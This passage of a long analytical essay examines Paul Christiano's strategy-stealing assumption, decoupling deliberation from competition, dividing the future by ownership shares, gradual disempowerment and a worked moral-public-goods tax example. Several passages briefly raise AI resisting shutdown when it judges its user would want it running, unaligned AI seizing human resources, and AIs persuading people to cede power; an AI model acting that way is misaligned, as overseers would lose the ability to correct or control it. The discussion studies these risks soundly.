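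Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for an alignment research newsletter, agreed that if people had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and weren't fighting among themselves, they would probably keep at least 99%. But he doubted that these conditions would ever hold, and was a little confused about how people would reach them. He usually worried about futures where people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, and he expected unaligned AIs to take most of the resources in those futures. He could see one route to Christiano's starting point, in which AI improves gradually, many groups have it, and most of it is aligned, but someone builds an unaligned system by accident or out of malice.

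It is fair, then, to say that Christiano offered a forecast, but a conditional and approximate one, and only about humans taken together.

### "An OK outcome"

The most direct evidence that the phrase shifts in meaning is in the discussion beneath the essay, and it involves Christiano's own usage. Dai complained that the word "assumption" sounded like something Christiano took for granted, while Dai and others had started using it for a research goal, which was to work on whatever would make the claim true. Christiano answered that he had meant something one assumes for the purpose of an argument. For example, he might defend a method of aligning AI by saying that under a strategy-stealing assumption "this AI would result in an OK outcome". He agreed that the name was poor for the research goal and said he would be happy to have a better one.

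This example prompted Dai to separate the narrow claim, about flexible influence alone, from the stronger one, about an acceptable outcome. Dai guessed that Christiano now meant the stronger claim, and said that people slide between the two, "including me sometimes and you in this instance". Dai suggested using a separate term for each. Christiano did not answer.

The gap between the two claims is large. A trustee who looks after an estate until the heirs come of age has done the job if the estate is intact when they inherit. Whether the family then does well depends on the heirs, who may gamble the estate away, fall out over it, or be talked into giving it up. Christiano's definition corresponds to the trustee's job, but in his example sentence he claims that the family will do well. In his defence, he may have had other premises in mind, as people usually do when they argue "under an assumption".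 But he didn't state them there, so readers had some reason to think that matching an unaligned AI was enough for a good future.

Later writers used the phrase both for a test and for an ideal. Shah's summary keeps to the narrow claim, since he discusses only who ends up controlling resources. Carlsmith replaced Christiano's group of humans who haven't yet made up their minds with goodness itself. In Christiano's version, misers falling behind would count as a failure just as much as nurses falling behind.

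Dai thought Christiano was equally unclear about the "short-term preferences" that his kind of AI would follow. They seemed very narrow to Dai when Christiano was arguing that the AI would be safe (it helps arrange the appointment) and much broader when he was arguing that it would be competitive (it acquires influence for its user). Christiano replied that he meant the preferences people would have after ideal reflection, about near-term things such as control, knowledge and resources. A user may be unable to tell whether they are still in control of a complicated situation, so an AI that relied on their present impression could not do much to keep them in control.

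This answer explains how an aligned AI could plan further ahead than its user, but it complicates the idea that "humans can decide later". Dai asked what happens if a user tries to switch the AI off and the AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that an AI's willingness to be corrected would depend on what its user would want on reflection, and said that people might choose to enforce it in all cases as a safeguard. Without that safeguard, a person's influence over the future could depend on how well an AI had guessed what they would want on reflection.

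### Letting machines compete while people think

Christiano came closest to stating a goal in his later essay on decoupling deliberation from competition. He described AI alignment as one step towards something broader. He wanted people to have "the time, space, and safety to grow and change" in whatever way they decide, individually and collectively.

Christiano used "competition" to mean making money, running political campaigns, buying advertisements to persuade people, and fighting wars. Competition changes the people who take part in it, pushing them to become the kind of people who win fights, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt whatever ideas spread best. He expected competition to grow faster and more complex over the next hundred years, and was afraid that it would lead to a future people did not want.

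He explained the remedy with two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could pause their competition until they had worked out what they wanted. But a real pause would have to stop fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage, and he thought this too uncertain to rely on. Or they could go on competing and try to keep the competition from affecting their conclusions. Without AI they can only partly do this, because many years of struggle will change who they are.

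With aligned AI, Alice and Bob could each delegate the struggle to systems that make money, fight if necessary, and keep their owner safe. Eventually the two would contribute so little to the competition that they might as well spend their time thinking. Once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted, they would tell their systems how to use what the systems had gathered. Christiano noted that this plan is closely related to the strategy-stealing assumption. They are related because the plan works only if Alice's systems can keep up while she is still undecided.

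Misaligned AI would tie competition and deliberation together more tightly than ever. Alice's best way to compete might be to build systems that seek power for themselves, and society would end up pursuing whatever the most competent systems usually pursue. Christiano said that discussions of alignment often drift into questions about what people really want and how to handle their conflicting desires. He thought those questions important, and insisted that the answers shouldn't depend on which values are easiest to give an AI. People shouldn't settle their disagreements in favour of revenue just because the most profitable design is good at raising revenue and bad at everything else.

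He pictured the deliberation as surprisingly ordinary. He expected technology to advance enormously, perhaps within 50 to 100 years, while many of the people alive today went on living in ways they would recognise. They would raise new generations, argue about moral and political philosophy, and change themselves cautiously, a little at a time. He saw this slow community as the main thread of the human story, and the one that "gradually expands to fill the universe". His hope was about how people reach their conclusions, and he did not say which galaxies should belong to whom.

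### What Christiano conceded

Persuasion doesn't fit Christiano's scheme. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other and settle their differences, but each can also filter what they say, mislead, or play on the other's fears. This gives both a motive to become smarter quickly, to manipulate the other or avoid being fooled, even if both would rather take things slowly. Christiano did not think alignment solves this. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart for a very long time, but they would then learn little from each other, and either might have turned hostile by the time they met again. They could also agree early on to avoid some kinds of manipulation. He expected the process to be messy and did not think people could completely separate deliberation from competition.

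Changes in the balance of power cause a different problem. Suppose Alice and Bob start talking before they know who will come out ahead. They talk at a comfortable pace while their AI systems compete at full speed, and one of them becomes vastly more influential long before they reach an agreement. At the start, both would have promised to treat the loser with respect. Afterward, the winner has much less reason to. Christiano suggested possible solutions, which he admitted were pretty weird. Alice and Bob could avoid news of the competition until they reached an agreement. Or, if Alice won, she could simulate what Bob would have done in her place, so carefully that she could not tell whether she was the real winner or a character in Bob's simulation.

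He also worried that protecting everybody's resources would protect foolishness. If decoupling worked perfectly, what people ended up with would not depend on how well they deliberated. Alice might decide never to think seriously about what to do with her resources, Bob's community might have such bad habits of reasoning that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie might be careless enough to go mad or build a misaligned AI. Normally they would all lose ground to people with more sense, but with decoupling they might not, and enormous resources could go to projects that nobody really likes.

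Christiano called competition a sanity check and found the prospect of losing it scary, though on balance he favoured decoupling. He suggested keeping some safe kinds of competition, such as states competing to be great places to live, and perhaps limiting people's choices until they had shown reasonably high competence. He expected any version of decoupling to benefit some people at others' expense. A limit on political advertising, for example, hurts those with the most money to spend on it, and they may resist while they can.

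Dai challenged the sanity check most forcefully, asking whether people learned to deliberate only because competition forced them to. Dai argued that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal who they are. Dai already saw signs of decline on both the left and the right of American politics.

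Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding would be widespread and permanent. When asked for numbers, he guessed that people would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through easy failures of deliberation, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through hard ones. Competition might halve the easy failures and would do little about the hard ones, so by his figures the sanity check would save about five percentage points. Dai's guess for the total loss was "easily >50%". Christiano's numbers make sense only if most people eventually give up bad ideas without being forced to, and Dai asked what mechanism would make that happen.

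In the same exchange, Christiano said his greatest fear within the easy 10% was that people would use AI to lock in a poor view before they had finished thinking. He called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment, and was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible.

### Property and the ideal

Critics who say that Christiano wanted a future divided among owners can quote his reply to Dai, where he said the prototypical decoupling he had in mind was a world with "secure property rights + high quality of life for everyone". He was describing the kind of world in which he hoped people would deliberate, not a test for AI systems, and he listed property rights first.

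Christiano's remark sounds less like a creed in context. He and Dai were discussing whether societies go backwards when nothing forces them to improve, and Christiano observed that insecure property and threats of violence seem to play an essential part in many cases of backsliding. On this account, the purpose of secure property is to let people think without having to fight. He also paired it with a good life for everyone, which property rights alone cannot provide for people who own nothing.

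Several passages in the 2019 essay are hard to reconcile with an ideal of ownership. Christiano doubted that powerful agents deciding the fate of the universe would each control a slice of it and make independent decisions about it. He expected them to trade, and thought they might care about what others did with their slices, as a person might care a great deal if someone on the far side of the galaxy were torturing animals. To help humans coordinate as well as machines with simple aims, he suggested that they could bargain over what to do with the universe before anyone knew who would hold power, then enter lotteries that concentrate influence in a winner's hands. He also suggested letting a vote overrule certain uses of resources.

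He also didn't treat the shares as something the majority couldn't change or override. He was willing to consider taxing savers, he remarked that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, and in another essay he discussed moral goods that people would pay for only if others did too. In the later essay, he wanted Alice and Bob to reach their agreement before they knew who was stronger. If he had thought that shares ought to settle the outcome, he would have had no reason to hide them from Alice and Bob.

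The evidence that Christiano offered division by shares as his picture of the good future is therefore weak. His ideal was a world in which people deliberate freely and competition does not decide what they conclude.

The critics are right, however, that decoupling protects whatever people hold when it begins, and that Christiano gave no reason why deliberation should start from those holdings and not from a fairer division. He may have thought that people would correct the division as they deliberated, but Alice, who has decided never to think about the question, would have to be persuaded or taxed. Writers who now defend ownership of the future for its own sake cannot cite him for a reason to start from current holdings.

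## Dividing the future by shares: the case and the objections

Some writers have defended a future in which people own shares roughly in proportion to what they hold today, as good or at least good enough. Christiano never argued for this, and their best argument doesn't depend on what he meant. It starts from how much people disagree about how to live.

### Room for different futures

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known version of the argument in "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed a few dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Emma Goldman, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought it couldn't, so he proposed a framework in which people may join others to build whatever community they like, as long as nobody imposes a vision on anyone else. One community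 might be a monastery and another a commune that bans private property, and either may be strict with its members if they are free to leave. Nozick also doubted that anybody could design the best community in advance. He expected people to find good ones by trying many and abandoning those that disappointed them.

A future divided by shares could give this framework more room than the Earth has. If a thousand groups each control a thousandth of the reachable stars, one group can build the life it wants without first persuading the other 999. If its idea is terrible, it spoils only its own share. A group that hasn't made up its mind can store its resources and decide later, which is the point of Christiano's flexible influence.

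Distance eases one problem that Nozick acknowledged, that neighbouring communities interfere with each other. It worsens another, the difficulty of leaving a community, because a child born into a strict one a thousand light years from the next can't easily leave. The framework also doesn't explain why one person should have a galaxy and another a moon. Nozick thought people were entitled to their property only if they, and those they got it from, had acquired it justly, and he accepted that past injustices should be corrected.

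There would be less reason to divide the future if everyone would agree after enough thought. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mostly reject that hope in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very capable AI. People today agree about the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres in any direction, but after a hundred miles a small difference in heading has put them far apart. Even two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently, and each might then think the other's ideal future nearly worthless.

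If that is right, an arrangement that works without agreement has a large advantage over one that has to wait for it.

### What owners could gain by trading

Owners can also trade what they hold. A multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin showing Julius Caesar can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have the money. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people with different moral views could do the same on a vast scale. Suppose most people would be content if the Milky Way became a wonderful place by ordinary standards, while a small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible everywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get a future very close to the best they could imagine.

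The minority in this example ends up with nearly everything, however much it owned at the start. So in the strongest argument for shares, a share is something to bargain with, not a proportional slice that everyone should keep.

Some obstacles to such bargains might shrink. AI negotiators could spend enormous effort looking for deals, and AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. Owners would also still want different things. Some would pay extra for nearby stars or rocky planets, and some would be more willing than others to wait, or to gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. A minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well, provided this cost the majority little.

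How much each side gains depends on whether the same resources can serve both. Suppose two groups each hold half of everything, and one cares only about pleasure and the other mainly about wisdom. If they split the resources, each gets half of what it could have had. If they instead build one society of people who are both happy and wise, each group might find it, for illustration, 90% as good as a society built purely to its own taste. Two groups who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't do this. Although they seem to have more in common with each other, either would probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist.

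MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful about people with unlimited appetites for resources, who would value a billionth galaxy as much as the first. Two such groups with different aims have little to offer each other. These people may well include altruists, but they may also include people who want endless copies of themselves or endless shrines to their own image. As a rough guess, if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people with unlimited appetites. If holdings were equal and bargains among these people mostly failed, the altruists would control about 1% of the group's resources.

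The other danger is threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat many of them unless an animal lover pays. Either way, the world is worse by the animal lover's standards than if the threatener had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried one out.

Carrying out only a few threats could do enormous damage. Suppose owners spend 1% of all resources on doing the worst things they have threatened. If a bad thing counts as much as an equally large good one, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1, and an empty universe would have been better. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that without threats, trade would probably bring about a "mostly-great" future, one with most of the value it could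 have had, unless the correct moral view is one of the insatiable ones. With threats, trade would probably fail to bring about such a future on most of the views they consider. Existing laws forbid many kinds of extortion, but not every threat that could destroy value, and a legal system that ruled out all such threats might be neither stable nor acceptable to everyone.

Bargains are also easier to strike before people become immensely rich. People of ordinary means can get most of what they want from a modest fortune, and might gladly give up distant galaxies in exchange for one. Once they are immensely rich and have satisfied their ordinary wants, only their insatiable wants are left, so they are harder to buy out. A bargain needs a variety of owners as well, because if a handful of people hold all the power, the group may include no one who holds the best values.

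MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5–10%. He and Moorhouse found compromise between differing owners more promising than universal agreement, which counts in favour of dividing the future by shares. But compromise depends on conditions that shares alone don't create.

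### Who the owners would be

One of those conditions is that many people hold shares. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, in Astral Codex Ten, summarises an argument by Rudolf Laine that ownership would freeze. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead through effort. Everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same rate of return. Total wealth may grow very fast, but each person's fraction of it never changes.

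Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become more and more concentrated. They apply Piketty's model, in which wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns, but they think he was wrong that this has been happening for centuries. Tools such as hammers needed workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated more tools, each new one earned less and wages rose. Robots that can do any job don't need workers, so returns no longer fall in this way and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots.

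Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Ownership of company stock is even more unequal, at over 0.9, and stock should gain far more from automation than an ordinary house. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved and earned at the same rate, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

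Trammell and Patel don't expect equal returns either. Ordinary savers usually can't invest in private companies while they are growing fastest, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. When the two published the essay, Patel described the likely result as the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Neither welcomes this. They want a steep, progressive global tax on capital, but admit it would be hard to arrange because robot factories can move almost anywhere.

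Alexander replied to this kind of worry that even the losers would be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he treated oligarchy as a narrow possibility between total annihilation and plenty. Even under oligarchy, he thought, people could count on charity. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander's worst case was owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculated that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. For people who own nothing to live as well as they do now, others would have to give them about 1% of all wealth, or 0.0001% if the economy grows a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

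The numbers are right if being fine means living as well as people do today, but they matter less if a smaller share means a shorter life. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) makes this objection in reply to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to the critic, the scenario ends with people free to trade claims on distant galaxies for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before advanced AI come to own much of space permanently. The critic points out that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and minds ultimately need usable energy to run. An owner of one galaxy who cared only about living as long as possible would live for an extraordinarily long time, but only about a thousandth as long as an owner of a thousand galaxies with the same goal.

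Extra mansions lose their appeal after the first few, but extra years of life may not. If so, "good enough" describes the first few centuries better than the whole future. The same critic places the scenario between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well things are likely to go, and would think humanity lucky to get it.

### Whether anyone would honour the titles

All of these writers assume that the owners' claims survive. A title deed works because somebody stronger than a thief is willing to enforce it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold even though the Aztecs regarded it as theirs. An AI that could overpower every army on Earth would respect share registrations only if its goals led it to do so.

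Several unaligned AIs might respect one another's property, because they would lose a lot by fighting an equal. But they would have no such reason to respect the property of humans. Rival empires have likewise recognised each other's borders while seizing land from people too weak to resist. Even an AI that followed human law could probably persuade its owners to sign everything away. If AI is unaligned, the objection is close to decisive, and few defenders of ownership dispute it.

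They have a better answer for aligned AI. Companies might keep training their systems to act like good remote workers, who serve customers well, obey the law and answer to a board. The systems that run the economy would then obey property law too. Anyone who wanted them to serve one man instead would have to get the change past engineers, shareholders and eventually the government, and some of these people would object or resign. A society that automates within a few years may also lack the time to replace its basic institutions.

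That answer relies on a particular kind of alignment. An AI loyal to one executive would have no reason to yield to the board's legal authority. An AI that cared about everybody's interests might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built. Only AI that defers to existing law protects existing owners, and only as long as the people who can change that law leave it alone. If a committee of officials and executives directed the most capable systems, it might honour its own members' shares and neglect the rest. New elites have often displaced old ones after a change in technology.

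Agreements also become harder to enforce over long distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a trade between two distant owners, Andy and Earl. Earl runs hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) for Andy, and two million years later finds out that Andy has cheated. Earl can stop, but Andy has already benefited for two million years, and the news may take even longer to reach Andy's other trading partners. The proposed remedy is to send a superintelligent guard with every spacecraft, so that the law would be enforced from the time settlers arrive.

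### Owning without deciding

A person might keep legal ownership of a share of the future and still lose any say over what happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. They say economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers to fund them, and they need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. If AI did all this work, the need would disappear, and competition would push out any firm or government that kept humans involved.

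Some states already fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes, and they tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put every state in that position. Humans might remain rich in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, while most economic activity went into computing projects unrelated to what people wanted. Redistribution wouldn't solve the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them.

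Tom Davidson, who spent a couple of days on the paper, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if wages vanish, humans will still own the capital. An aligned AI could invest for its owner as well as anything else could. If AIs earned wages, these would fall towards the cost of running them, because anyone can make another copy, so AIs could save little. He therefore expected power to become concentrated among a few humans. He thought either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment was about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI.

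Kulveit replied with the example of the British Crown. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, descends from offices that collected customs in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a great deal of say over customs and could spend the proceeds. It still collects money in the king's name, but he has very little say in how much it collects or what the government does with it. Kulveit suggested that human owners could similarly lose control of income that AI earns in their name.

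One commenter thought this example supported the opposite conclusion, because kings lost their power by force rather than through a slow, unnoticed process. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was executed in France. British kings agreed to give up their remaining power only after that, when asked. The modern equivalent would be AIs taking several countries by force while the rest surrendered, which is the usual AI takeover scenario.

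The commenter has the stronger argument about how power moves, but Kulveit's point depends only on the outcome. The revenue stayed in the monarch's name after the monarch lost control of it, so anyone counting shares by name would have recorded no change.

The commenter also saw a gentler cause. Most good writers were commoners, so the court at Versailles read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because its own supporters were duller. AIs might likewise write everything worth reading and argue for handing power to AIs. But unlike writers as witty as Voltaire, AI writing would not be scarce. Even if people who favored human control paid for only 1% of it, their 1% might be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and readers might prefer it.

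Davidson had assumed that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. Kulveit objected that the person nominally in charge of a large organisation is often its servant. He thought a government's AIs would either be aligned with the government as an institution, leaving humans to rubber-stamp the AIs' decisions, or with the president personally, turning a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that their AIs had begun to serve the state against them, and change the AIs' instructions. He expected the people in office to keep their power while others lost theirs. Neither he nor Kulveit thought ordinary citizens would keep much influence by default.

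Another participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. Someone replied that the same rules would keep most AIs out too, so the rules favor humans with access over humans without it, rather than AIs over humans.

Trammell and Patel see reason for hope because ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even after they are no longer needed for production. They would need enough to demand a say in the laws, but hopefully not enough to wreck the world. The essay compares this to how people once kept fit through physical work and, when that work disappeared, sensibly went to the gym. Its main equivalent of the gym is the tax on capital, which brings back Kulveit's worry, because collecting it requires a state that still answers to the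 people it would benefit.

### A language nobody owns

Even owners with full control may lose things that nobody can own a share of. Suppose two thousand families in a valley speak a language spoken nowhere else. They hold equal shares of a great fortune, and every family has an excellent AI that manages its money, obeys it and translates perfectly. Teaching a child the language takes years, and the child can manage without it because the AI is always there to interpret. One family after another decides to spend the time on something else. Sixty years later, only the old people speak the language. The songs survive as recordings, and at the valley's public meetings, where people used to argue in their own words, each family now relies on its AI's private translation.

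No family's share has fallen and no AI has misbehaved. If the families preferred the extra time to the language, nothing has gone wrong. But each family may have been willing to teach its children if the others had done so too. In that case they have all lost something they wanted, and no family could have prevented it alone, because a living language can't be divided into two thousand shares for families to maintain separately. The families might have pooled money for schools and festivals, but whether people would do so in practice is a large, separate question.

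Kulveit and colleagues describe a related loss. Many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making art and spreading knowledge, but remain marginal in the countries around them. Their members can produce more culture while having less effect on the wider culture.

Davidson found that shared decisions were a problem for strategy-stealing when he tested his own optimism. He imagined a society that was going badly wrong, in which a few clear-sighted people tried strategy-stealing by giving their values to successor AIs and letting these compete. They should be able to keep their fraction of the world's wealth, but that fraction might be under 1%. If their idea of a good future included real people working out together what to do, their AIs could simulate the discussion, but a simulation might miss much of the value. And if society voted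 on how to use the stars, the minority would lose, because a small group can't copy the strategy of being a majority. Davidson found these points more convincing than he had expected.

Forethought's essay on enforcement gives examples of goods that could be provided on a galactic scale, such as scientific research or defence against aliens. Governments on Earth pay for goods like these through compulsory taxes, and the essay suggests that this might be the best method in space as well.

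Collective decisions can also harm minorities. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority can ban things it doesn't value but a minority values highly. For example, most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelics, although these drugs arguably do little social harm. People may also vote to show which side they belong to. The valley's families might need secure shares to stop a hostile majority outside from closing their schools, though those shares won't make the children fluent.

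### Wealth as the basis for a say

The remaining objection is that if influence over the future follows wealth, the quarter of Americans with no wealth have no influence, and a person's say depends on birth, luck and the decade in which AI arrives. In a fully automated economy, nobody's income would come from work or talent, which weakens the common defense that inequality rewards them. A right to keep one's house is also much easier to justify than a right to influence the fate of the galaxies in proportion to one's wealth. Money has never been the only source of political influence, and most democracies try, with mixed success, to limit how much influence it can buy.

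The critic of *AI 2040* adds that if people expect to keep for ever whatever they hold when AI arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as possible first and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains.

Giving everyone an equal share would remove much of the objection, but only if the shares stayed equal. After the Soviet Union fell, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The critic would therefore forbid people to sell their claims on space, the way many countries forbid the sale of organs. Another suggestion is to assign only the nearest thousand light years now and let later generations allocate each further shell. A reader objected that people could multiply their claims by cloning themselves, and the critic proposed counting all of a person's clones as one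 person.

### What "it was only a test" answers

If the strategy-stealing assumption was only ever a test of AI systems, the complaint about wealth is no objection to it, because the test never depended on who deserved their share. The same is true of the valley, where the AIs managed their owners' fortunes as well as any system could have.

Part of the objection about title deeds describes what the test is for. Christiano used "resources" to mean things people actually control, such as energy, computers and defensible positions. If an unaligned AI seizes someone's galaxy when an aligned AI with equal resources should have been able to prevent it, the aligned AI has failed the test. But the aligned AI has done nothing wrong if a government lawfully taxes the galaxy away.

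Kulveit's objection is harder to set aside. The test counts only influence that people can direct, so a king who can't spend his own revenue counts as having lost, even if he keeps his title. But the test also judges each system by how well it serves its user, and the user may be a ministry or a corporation. A ministry's AI could pass by keeping its user level with every rival ministry in the world, even if citizens lost all control over the ministry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems is not enough, and anyone who claims that people will remain in charge if AI systems pass the test still has to answer that objection.

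People who make shares the goal have to answer all of the objections. They need someone to enforce ownership, and some assurance that an owner's instructions will still be followed. They could accept the objection about wealth and start everyone off with equal shares, with rules against selling them off. That would be fairer than starting from today's holdings, and it would leave each group free to live as it liked. But equal shares would not have saved the valley's language, because the families there already had them.

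## The reply that share-holders can pool their resources

The valley's two thousand families could have saved their language together, and owning shares would not have stopped them. Defenders of a future divided into shares can say the same about parliaments, public services and commons (resources that a group owns and manages together), since people who want them can use their shares to build them.

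The reply has force because every institution needs resources to carry out its decisions. If aligned AI has let humans keep 99% of the world's influence, they can pool half or all of it, and they can take a few centuries to decide. No constitution, however good, would recover that influence from an unaligned AI that had taken it. So people who want democracy and people who want secure shares both need aligned AI to be competitive.

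### Ways for owners to act together

The devices that Christiano suggested in 2019, to help humans coordinate as well as machines with simple aims, would serve here too.

One way to pool resources is a lottery that concentrates influence. Suppose a hundred owners each hold 1% of some resource, and a project they all favour needs one person in charge. They agree on terms and draw lots, and the winner runs all hundred shares on those terms. Each owner has a one in a hundred chance of controlling everything, which on average equals a guaranteed 1%. Anyone who would be miserable to lose their 1% won't consider the two equally good, so the lottery suits resources that people hold for distant purposes better than it suits their homes.

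Owners can also agree in advance on how to divide the gains from working together fairly. If Ann and Ben can each make 10 alone but 30 in total together, they have 10 extra to share, and each may hold out for nearly all of it until the deal collapses. A rule that gives them 15 each gets the project started. Owners can also leave their resources with someone they all trust, much as a solicitor holds a buyer's money until a house sale goes through.

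Christiano's other device is a vote that could overrule certain uses of resources. Owners can stay out of a lottery or a joint project, but the vote has to bind even those who disagree with it. His scheme therefore already contained something like a legislature, although how to allot the votes is a large question.

These devices help people who already want to act together. An owner also needs a reason to act with others, and Christiano took up that question four months later.

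### The nobles and the peasants

In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagined a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together receive about 90% of all income. Welfare depends on the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good. Each noble cares roughly as much about themselves as about all the peasants put together.

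Suppose a peasant earns $1 a day and a noble earns $10,000, so that a dollar does the peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does the noble. Suppose also that each noble cares about themselves a million times as much as about any one peasant. Giving a peasant a dollar is then worth only about a hundredth (10,000 / 1,000,000) as much to a noble as keeping it, so no noble gives.

If the king taxes each of the thousand nobles a dollar, the peasants receive a thousand dollars. Each noble values a dollar given to the peasants at a cent, so the total is worth $10 to each noble, who loses only $1. A noble can therefore reasonably refuse to give a dollar alone and still vote for the tax. Christiano calls this redistribution a moral public good, because every noble values the result on moral grounds, whoever pays for it, but none will pay for it alone.

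The nobles' preferred tax rate takes a little calculus. If the rate is t, a noble keeps a fraction 1 − t of their income. The tax raises $10 million × t a day, or $10t for each peasant, so a peasant's income rises from 1 to 1 + 10t. Because a noble gives equal weight to their own welfare and the peasants' average welfare, the tax changes the noble's satisfaction by

ln(1 − t) + ln(1 + 10t).

As the tax rate t rises, the noble loses more income to help the peasants. The noble's preferred rate is where the marginal loss equals the marginal benefit, 1/(1 − t) = 10/(1 + 10t), which gives t = 0.45. At 45%, a noble's income falls from $10,000 to $5,500 and a peasant's rises from $1 to $5.50. The noble values this slightly more than tripling their own income while the peasants' incomes stay the same.

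Christiano wrote that the nobles prefer a 90% tax, which is true only in a weak sense. At 90%, a noble's income falls to a tenth and a peasant's rises tenfold, and since ln(0.1) + ln(10) = 0, the noble is about indifferent between that tax and no tax. In *Moral public goods example*, IssaRice calculated that the highest tax nobles would accept is 2 − 1/f, where f is the fraction of all wealth they hold at the start. With f = 10/11, this is also 90%. The rate nobles would choose for themselves is always half that maximum, which here is 45%. Christiano's essay also supports 45%, since he says the tax stops being a much better deal once the two classes have roughly equal total incomes, which happens at that rate.

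IssaRice's formula also shows when the argument stops applying. If the nobles hold two thirds of all wealth, they will accept a tax of up to 50% and prefer 25%. If they hold half or less, they want no tax, however rich each of them is. The argument depends on the share of wealth the rich hold between them, because that determines how much their combined money can do.

The kingdom's numbers were chosen to be extreme, but the argument can also work with milder ones. The rich gain from the first dollar of tax if the product of three numbers is above 1: the number of payers per recipient, how many times more good a dollar does a recipient than a payer, and the weight each payer gives to all the recipients together, relative to themselves. In the kingdom, the product is 1/1,000 × 10,000 × 1 = 10. Christiano also gave an example with a billion rich people and a billion poor ones, where a dollar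 does a poor person a hundred times as much good and each rich person cares five times as much about themselves as about all the poor. The product there is 1 × 100 × 1/5 = 20. But if a dollar did the kingdom's peasants only a hundred times as much good as it does the nobles, the product would be 0.1, and the nobles would vote the tax down.

Christiano thought this reasoning could justify redistributing roughly 30% to 70% of income, but not 99%. He admitted that purely selfish people would lose. He would have been happy to excuse them from paying, but one can't simply ask people whether they want to pay tax. He applied the same reasoning to other things that people value without using them, including exploration, the arts, wild species, and protection against human extinction.

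Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". Christiano was arguing against Friedman's son David, who had claimed that if nearly everyone wants to feed a hungry man, someone kind will do it without help from the state. Christiano's counterexample is a kingdom where everyone wants to feed the man but he still goes hungry.

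The kingdom example partly answers the objection that a future of owners would have no room for collective action. Its nobles are owners who don't especially favor government, yet they would vote for a large tax on themselves. Whether owners would pay without a tax is a separate problem, because each noble would do even better if only the other 999 paid. *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano, 2020) later proposed a norm for funding public goods.

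### A million galaxies

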